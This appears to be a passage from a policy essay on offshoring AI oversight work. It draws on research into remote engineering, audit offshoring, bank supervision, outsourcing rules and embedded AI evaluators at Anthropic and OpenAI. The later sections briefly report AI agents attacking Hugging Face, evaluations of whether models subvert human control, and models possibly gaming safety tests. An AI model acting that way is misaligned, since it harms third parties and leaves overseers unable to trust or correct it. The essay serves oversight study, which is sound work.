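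The data cover 1,055 engineers and 174,014 review comments. Sitting near teammates increased the comments an engineer received by 18.3%, or about 1.5 per program. Comments from people outside the team showed no such difference, so it is unlikely that the teams in one building had been doing work that needed more review. People who sat together also asked more follow-up questions online, so being able to talk in person added to written feedback instead of replacing it.

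Teams split by the ten-minute walk exchanged about as little feedback as teams spread over several states. Having even one colleague in another building was associated with 14.5% less feedback among the teammates who still sat together, perhaps because the daily meeting had moved online for everyone. A bank that puts a whole validation team in Bengaluru avoids this problem, but one that adds two people in Bengaluru to a team of eight in New York may reduce feedback among those eight.

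When the retailer later told engineers to come in three days a week, those whose whole team worked in one place became 1.4 percentage points less likely than others to introduce a serious bug. This is a big improvement because such bugs occur in only 3.5% of programs, but the two kinds of team differed more by then than they had before the pandemic. Experienced engineers also wrote about 0.6 more programs a month once they were away from their teammates, in a company where two a month was typical. Measuring only output would therefore have made distance look helpful.

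The study covers one company, and more comments don't always mean that reviewers catch more faults.

Distance seems, however, to have had little effect on the quality of Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. A few thousand developers, all Microsoft staff, wrote it in 59 buildings across Asia, Europe and North America. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) counted the failures in more than 3,000 program files during the six months after release. Files written by developers in several regions had 9.2% more failures than files from a single region. Once the researchers allowed for the number of developers on each file, the gap shrank to 4.6%, which could be due to chance. They also checked whether managers had given the scattered teams easier work, but the two groups of files barely differed in complexity or in how often they changed.

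The adjustment for team size may hide some of the harm from distance, since a file may need more people because the work is spread out. Bird and colleagues describe a study by Herbsleb and Mockus of the telecoms company Lucent, where changes to software took an average of 5 days at a single site and 12.7 days across sites. That gap was also no longer significant after Herbsleb and Mockus accounted for the number of people and the size of the change. They suspected that distance caused delay indirectly, by requiring more people.

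The two software studies agree that any harm from separation starts at short distances and doesn't grow with distance. At Microsoft, before adjusting for team size, Vista files written in two neighboring buildings had 15% more failures than files written in one building, while files written on different continents had 5% fewer. A bank's validator who works in a different New York building from the developers may therefore miss nearly as much casual conversation with them as a validator in Bengaluru does.

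Microsoft's sites were unusually well connected. They shared a pay scale and tools, no site feared closure if another did better, and engineers on different continents often had the same manager. Bird and colleagues don't show which of these mattered, and they wouldn't expect the same result from an outsourced project. Hierarchy seems to have mattered more than location. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili found in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* that the complexity of the organization behind a piece of Vista could predict that piece's failures. Bird and colleagues consider such measures much stronger indicators of quality than location.

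### Audits with staff in India

Financial audits are closer to AI oversight than software development is, because the work consists of checking. Large audit firms send part of it to shared service centers, which resemble capability centers. Their staff help the main audit team remotely, usually in junior roles, according to Going Concern's *Firms Tell the PCAOB There’s an Offshoring Brain Drain*. (Some of these centers are in the same country as the client, so figures for all of them overstate offshoring.)

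Two studies of offshore centers had different results. *Offshore Shared Services Center Usage by U.S. Big 4 Audit Engagement Teams* (Sherwood, 2025) used confidential data on individual audits by the four largest firms. Nearly all of these audits involved an offshore center. Those that relied on one more heavily took fewer hours and cost the client less, and Sherwood found no evidence that their quality was lower. But audit teams decide how much work to send offshore. If they send more when the client is simple, offshoring could lower quality without the comparison showing it.

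Kroeger (2024), in *Launch of Public Accounting Offshoring and Financial Reporting Quality*, instead studied what happened when firms began sending work to India. The difference-in-differences design lines up launches from different years and reweights the comparison group to resemble the affected one. After a launch, clients had to correct their published accounts more often. Most of the increase was in "revision" restatements, the milder kind. Fees rose, whereas Sherwood found lower fees where teams used the centers more.

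Kroeger and Sherwood could both be right about quality. Kroeger describes the problems as initial lapses, and a launch brings new staff and new procedures together. Sherwood compared heavy and light users after offshoring had become routine. If the early mistakes fade with practice, inexperience caused them rather than distance, and a company that judged an AI oversight center on its first year would be too pessimistic about it.

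Offshoring may also gradually erode skills at home, which neither study would detect. Auditors told the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, that young staff were missing out on basic work, according to CFO Brew's *Is the accounting shortage behind the drop in audit quality* (2024). At one firm, junior staff no longer tested clients' cash balances because people offshore did it, and a respondent expected the lack of experience to show once those juniors became managers. The same could happen in AI oversight, where an executive in New York who has never validated a model will find it harder to judge whether a report from Bengaluru is good.

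### Far from the system or far from the decision

Findings about bank examiners don't carry over directly to offshore AI reviewers, because distance affects their work differently. An examiner who has to travel farther sees less of the bank. An offshore reviewer can often see the model's code, test results and logs as well from Bengaluru as from New York, provided the company gives her access, but she is far from the person who can suspend the model. Much of what distant examiners lose is information about people, such as how a bank's executives think about risk. A remote reviewer might similarly miss that a model's developers were rushed, or that loan officers have stopped reading its warnings.

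Francis, Golshan and Hallman (2021), in *Does Distance Matter?*, studied people in a situation closer to hers: the partners who lead and answer for audits of US public companies. The chance of a misstatement in the client's accounts was 2.0% when the partner lived 10 kilometers from the client's headquarters, 2.5% at 100 kilometers and 3.0% at 500 kilometers. The pattern held when the researchers included only cases in which the audit office was near the client, so that the people doing most of the checking were nearby and only the partner was far away.

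Firms might send distant specialists to their riskiest clients, which would make distance look harmful even if it isn't. To address this, Francis and colleagues used the supply of partners in the client's own city, which affects how far away the partner lives but shouldn't affect how risky the client is. The result held, although a city with few audit partners may also have few good accountants, so the method doesn't fully rule out other explanations. Direct flights reduced the harm linked to distance. These partners were far from both the client and their own teams, and the study can't separate the effects of the two distances.

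*The Impact of National Office Governance on Audit Quality* (2025) addresses distance from headquarters more directly, using data on the local offices of the eight largest audit firms from 2005 to 2019. A local office can be near its client but far from the firm's national office, which is roughly the position of an offshore reviewer who sees a system well but works far from the decision makers. Clients were less likely to restate their accounts when the national office was closer or in a more similar time zone. New direct flights also improved audits, especially when the national office was short of time and resources. In an earlier version of the study, Choudhary found that smaller audit firms benefited less from being close to the national office.

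The studies differ in who was far from what:

| Who does the checking | Far from what they check? | Far from the decision maker? | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank examiners after an office closure | Yes | Little change | Gopalan and colleagues; Lim and colleagues |
| Managers from headquarters | Yes | No, they can act themselves | Strategic Finance |
| Audit teams near the client with a distant partner | No | Yes, and the partner is far from the client too | Francis and colleagues |
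| Local audit offices | Usually not | Yes | *The Impact of National Office Governance on Audit Quality* |
| Offshore audit staff | Far from the client but not from its files | Yes | Sherwood; Kroeger |

None of these studies measures AI oversight, and none covers content moderation or model validation. Even the work on national offices concerns the monitoring and expertise that headquarters provides. It suggests that a center in Bengaluru would do better work if decision makers in London took more interest in it. It doesn't test whether they are less likely to act on a warning because it came from Bengaluru.

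In *Distracted Auditors*, Hadjigavriel, Hansen and Vazquez studied years when a lawsuit unrelated to accounting drew an auditor's attention to one client. The auditor's other clients had more restatements in those years only if they were in a different city. Busy people seem to neglect whoever is farther away. An executive with too many reports to read might likewise neglect the ones from Manila.

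Information can also fail to pass between parts of the same organization. The US workplace safety regulator coordinates its field offices state by state. *Real Effects of Information Frictions Within Regulators* found that companies caught breaking the rules in one state broke them less there afterwards and more in other states, and that the regulator's offices in those other states didn't respond to the original violation. The cause looks more like poor information sharing within the regulator than distance.

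Emanuel and colleagues mention a study of Manchester's police, where messages had to lead to quick action. When emergency call staff worked close together, officers reached the scene sooner, but the call handler took longer to answer the next call. Closeness had a similar drawback at the retailer, where it took up senior engineers' time.

Most of these results also come from within the United States, where offices are at most a domestic flight and a few time zones apart. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos expect their finding to hold anywhere in the world, but they can't confirm that with their data. An analyst in Bengaluru who reports to New York works while her boss is asleep, and few of the offices in these studies dealt with such a large time difference.

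A large bank could run a better test on its own records. Responsibility for a model sometimes passes from an executive in Bengaluru to one in New York while the same validators in Bengaluru keep checking it. The bank could compare how often the validators' serious findings led to a change before and after the handover, using models that were not handed over as a control group. The validators, their pay and their view of the model would stay the same while the distance to the decision maker changed. The executive would also change, so the bank would need many handovers. The main obstacle is the number of findings, because even a simple comparison needs about 350 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% acted on to 60%.

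## Rules and arrangements meant to keep control

Most companies will decide where their reviewers should work before they have 700 serious findings. Those that put oversight in capability centers can give reasons other than cost. A reviewer far from the product team doesn't share its deadlines. A second time zone covers hours when headquarters is closed, India has people with skills that are scarce elsewhere, and local staff know languages and markets that executives don't.

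The argument about deadlines is partly right, because a validator who has watched a team work weekends to meet a launch date will find it harder to fail the team's model. But judging by the studies of bank examiners, reviewers at a distance lose more in information than they gain in detachment, and a separate reporting line like HSBC's protects a reviewer in any city. The argument also gets weaker as centers take on more AI development, because a reviewer in Bengaluru may then work beside the developers whose models she reviews and be close to their deadlines again.

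The value of round-the-clock cover depends on what the person on shift has the power to do. In winter, a nine-to-five shift in Bengaluru runs from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. in New York. Suppose a bank's chatbot starts revealing customers' account details at 11 p.m. in New York, and a reviewer in Bengaluru notices at 11:30. If she can switch it off, the leak lasts half an hour. If she can only email a manager who arrives at 9 a.m., it lasts ten hours. Even if both offices have full powers, two such shifts never overlap and cover only 16 hours, so nobody is watching in the New York evening. Offshore cover suits Waymo better because its agents in the Philippines respond directly to the car.

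The evidence on skills is thin but fairly encouraging. HSBC asks its Bengaluru hires for years of experience, and Sherwood found no sign that US audits got worse when they relied more on offshore staff. Kroeger found early lapses, which suggests that a new center needs time. The longer-term danger is that a bank may lose the skills at home that it would need to bring the work back, which the Reserve Bank of India (2025), the country's bank supervisor, lists among the risks of outsourcing.

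Knowledge of languages is the best of these reasons, but it applies to the fewest cases. A platform with reviewers in Chennai has no excuse for judging Tamil posts through an English machine translation. But knowing Tamil doesn't help those reviewers assess American credit models, and the Kenyans who moderated Tanzanian posts show that being in roughly the right region isn't enough. A company that chose Manila for its low wages can't cite local knowledge as a reason to review Brazilian posts there.

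### Rules on who may do control work

Under the Reserve Bank of India's directions of November 2025, work that a bank gives to another company in its own group counts as outsourcing. A commercial bank may not outsource internal audit, its compliance function, or decisions such as approving loans and judging whether a new customer has passed identity checks. It may outsource back-office work such as processing applications, even abroad, without prior approval. The board stays responsible, and it or one of its committees must review the records of all material outsourcing every six months.

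According to Legal Wires, the Reserve Bank has had specific conditions for offshore work since 2008, and the 2025 directions absorbed them. The bank wants assurance that foreign regulators won't obstruct its inspectors and that the data will survive if either company is liquidated.

Whether the ban applies depends on which company does the work, not on the country. It applies only to banks that operate in India, including the Indian branches of foreign banks, so it doesn't stop HSBC in London from validating its models in Bengaluru.

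The list of banned functions doesn't mention AI, but it covers some AI oversight indirectly. Suppose the reviewer in Manila who reverses loan refusals worked for an affiliate of an Indian bank. Each reversal would arguably be a decision to approve a loan, which the bank can't outsource. She could still study the refusals and report that the model rejects people who have recently moved house, but a rule meant to keep control with the bank would stop her from reversing those refusals. The directions also limit a service provider's staff to the customer information they need for their task. That protects customers, but a bank that reads "need" narrowly could withhold the field that would have shown her this pattern.

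In a June 2026 draft, reproduced in TaxGuru's *RBI invites comments on Harmonisation and Consolidation of Instructions*, the Reserve Bank proposed to go further and add risk management to the functions that banks may not outsource. Outside experts could still do specialized tasks under the supervision of the bank's chief risk officer. The draft doesn't name AI either, but it would probably cover the validation of an AI credit model, because it makes that officer responsible for improving the bank's quantitative risk management models. The Reserve Bank took comments until July 9 and planned to apply the rules from January 1, 2027. Foreign banks' Indian branches could deviate from them if they gave a reasonable explanation and got approval first.

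The draft also deals with warnings that nobody acts on. If an executive wanted to take a risk against the chief risk officer's advice without adequately reducing it, the decision would pass to the next more senior person. Executives could still overrule the officer, but the bank would have to report the case to its board. This would have made things harder for the managers at Standard Chartered who kept their Iranian business going after their own compliance staff objected.

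The European Central Bank has focused more on where staff work. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, international banks moved some of their business from London to the euro area, and the central bank feared that the new offices would be "empty shells" with their real managers elsewhere. In expectations published in 2018, it asked each euro-area bank to have enough capable local staff, including in risk control, to manage the risks that the bank took on. Such a bank may still use services from the rest of its group if its local managers can oversee them. The expectations concern trading and don't deal with AI, so they would affect a validator in Bengaluru only indirectly, because somebody in Frankfurt or Paris would have to understand her report well enough to challenge it.

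Britain relies more on holding a named person responsible. Its Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, doesn't regard outsourcing within a group as inherently safer than hiring a vendor. A bank can design its checks to reflect its greater influence over a sister company, but it can't skip them. Under the authority's principles for model risk, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital, a named senior manager must answer for the whole framework. The principles apply to AI models, so British rules cover AI oversight more directly than the Indian or European ones. They let the validator work anywhere, but a senior manager whose career is at stake has a reason to read the validator's reports, which a rule about location wouldn't provide.

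### What a firm can arrange for itself

A company can give reviewers written authority to pause a system without waiting for a regulator to act. The document would specify the system, the evidence that justifies a pause, how long the pause lasts and who may end it. For the leaking chatbot, it might let any reviewer take the bot offline for four hours after confirming two leaks. The EU's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary" authority, but companies will have to work out these details themselves.

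The document alone may not be enough. Standard Chartered's sanctions officers could have had access from Iran blocked at once, but they tried to persuade business managers instead. People may not use a power if doing so would annoy a colleague. Tying the pause to a fact, such as two confirmed leaks, should help because the reviewer then has to defend only that fact. The company also has to accept some mistaken pauses without punishing anyone, or reviewers will learn to wait for a third leak before pausing.

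A reporting line that bypasses the product team has a longer history, and banks already use it in Bengaluru. It removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it can't make senior leaders listen. Carolyn Wind could take the staff shortage at HSBC's US bank to the board's audit committee, and she still lost her job. To protect people in her position, the Indian draft would have the heads of risk, compliance and audit meet the board or its committee every quarter without the chief executive, and would require the board to approve their early removal. According to Wind, the board had lost confidence in her, so requiring its approval might not have saved her job. The draft would also require a bank to notify the regulator at least five working days before a compliance head left early, which could have mattered more.

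Staff exchanges can let a warning come from somebody the executive knows. A validator might spend three months in New York, or a model's owner might spend a month in Bengaluru. An executive who would pause a model only on the word of someone they know might then act on the validator's warning. The studies of flight times and managers' visits support this only indirectly, because neither followed people who swapped offices. The benefit also fades as staff leave. If a quarter of the staff at each office leave every year, only about 56% of the pairs who met will both still be there a year later.

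Planted test cases measure whether reviewers catch faults. The company adds invented cases with known faults to the ordinary queue, removes them before they affect a customer, and counts how many the reviewers report. Airports similarly use software to add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Planting faults should also help reviewers catch real ones, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers of a mostly reliable AI system rarely see a fault, and planted cases make faults more common.

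Planted faults also allow a fair comparison between offices, because each office can be given the same ones. A company would need to plant about 300 at each office to tell one that catches 80% of faults from one that catches 70%. It should also let some of the resulting warnings go all the way up to the executive, without revealing that they are tests. Otherwise it learns how alert its reviewers are but not whether anyone responds to their warnings.

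The remaining measure is the time from first warning to action, which companies could often calculate from records they already have. Standard Chartered took about four and a half years to block faxes from Iran, and nearly all of that time was spent waiting, so no one tracking the delay could have blamed the technology.

The time taken to fix a problem has to be counted from when the reviewer first reports it, not from when the report reaches headquarters, or the statistics may leave out the slowest stage. The average for closed cases can also mislead. If a bank fixes nine problems in five days each and leaves a tenth open for three years, that average is still five days. A list of the oldest open warnings would be more useful. Measuring delays also doesn't provide the staff to deal with them, as HSBC found with its notices about overdue alerts.

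### Outside evaluators with desks at AI companies

While multinationals have been moving oversight away from headquarters, leading AI companies have started to bring some of it inside. OpenAI and Anthropic had previously let outside researchers test their models, often just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and habits as well as on the model, and testers can't examine those by sending questions to a finished product. Apollo is an evaluator and stood to gain from better access, but the argument is sound.

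In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and announced the arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR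 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four "embedded assessors". Their tasks and limits differ a good deal:

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Anthropic decides which material it may redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
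| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

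Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request to see more, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

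OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September, so critics had expected more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the program fell short of Altman's pledge.

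These terms are useful for thinking about offshore reviewers because they separate working on site from the access people usually expect to come with it. An Apollo researcher may sit a few meters from an OpenAI engineer and be unable to ask her an unplanned question, while a bank's validator in Bengaluru can probably message any developer in the company. The validator is closer to the system in the sense that matters for finding faults. The AI companies' evaluators needed permission to see logs, training records and unfinished models, and a company can give that permission to someone in another country if it trusts the security there. It is harder to give a reviewer abroad the chance remarks of employees, who, Von Arx said, "tell you what you're missing."

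Being inside a company doesn't give an evaluator authority either, since none of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a model. The closest is Transluce's right to take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings and can delay a release, so Transluce has a short route to a decision maker. A validator abroad could have the same route if her company put it in writing.

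### What closeness costs

METR has so far learned more from closer access to Anthropic than it has been allowed to share. For an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk this time, but that Anthropic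 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers, which is plausible for data on computing power and training. The two reviews also covered different subjects, so comparing them isn't a clean test. But some redaction comes with access, since the more secrets an evaluator sees, the more there is to redact. Readers then have to take the conclusions largely on trust, so evidence that was hard for METR is, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, soft for the public.

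Trust matters more because people don't agree on how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that models may have learned to do well on the companies' tests. Evaluators of AI risk therefore rely mostly on judgment, rather than on shared rules like those an accountant applies when signing off a balance sheet, so any loyalties they have developed matter a great deal.

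In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw whatever access it grants. An evaluator who knows this might soften a finding to keep that access, perhaps without noticing.

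METR has some protection against financial dependence on AI companies. Anthropic doesn't pay it, and it takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its funding comes from individuals, foundations and government bodies. Transluce isn't taking a fee from OpenAI either, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. METR's published judgments don't look like favors, since its October review called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, even though it agreed that the risk was probably low. Still, financial dependence is easier to remove than the influence of friendship or the wish to be invited back, which don't appear in financial accounts.

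Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, who have a mixed record. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision before the financial crisis. Employees told him that colleagues deferred too much to the banks they supervised, and one reported seeing this "capture" set in within three weeks. That was one person's impression, but three weeks is half the length of Transluce's stay at OpenAI. Short postings and regular rotation would limit capture, but they would also replace evaluators just as they learn where to look.

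Distance is a crude protection against reviewers growing too close to the teams they oversee. A reviewer in Bengaluru who never meets the product team is unlikely to befriend its members, but she also misses what they would have told her. Separate pay and a separate boss can give a reviewer some independence without cutting her off from the team. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. With a legal right of access, evaluators would no longer have to fear losing their place inside the company. The New York Fed's examiners had such a right, but some of them still grew too close to the banks they examined.
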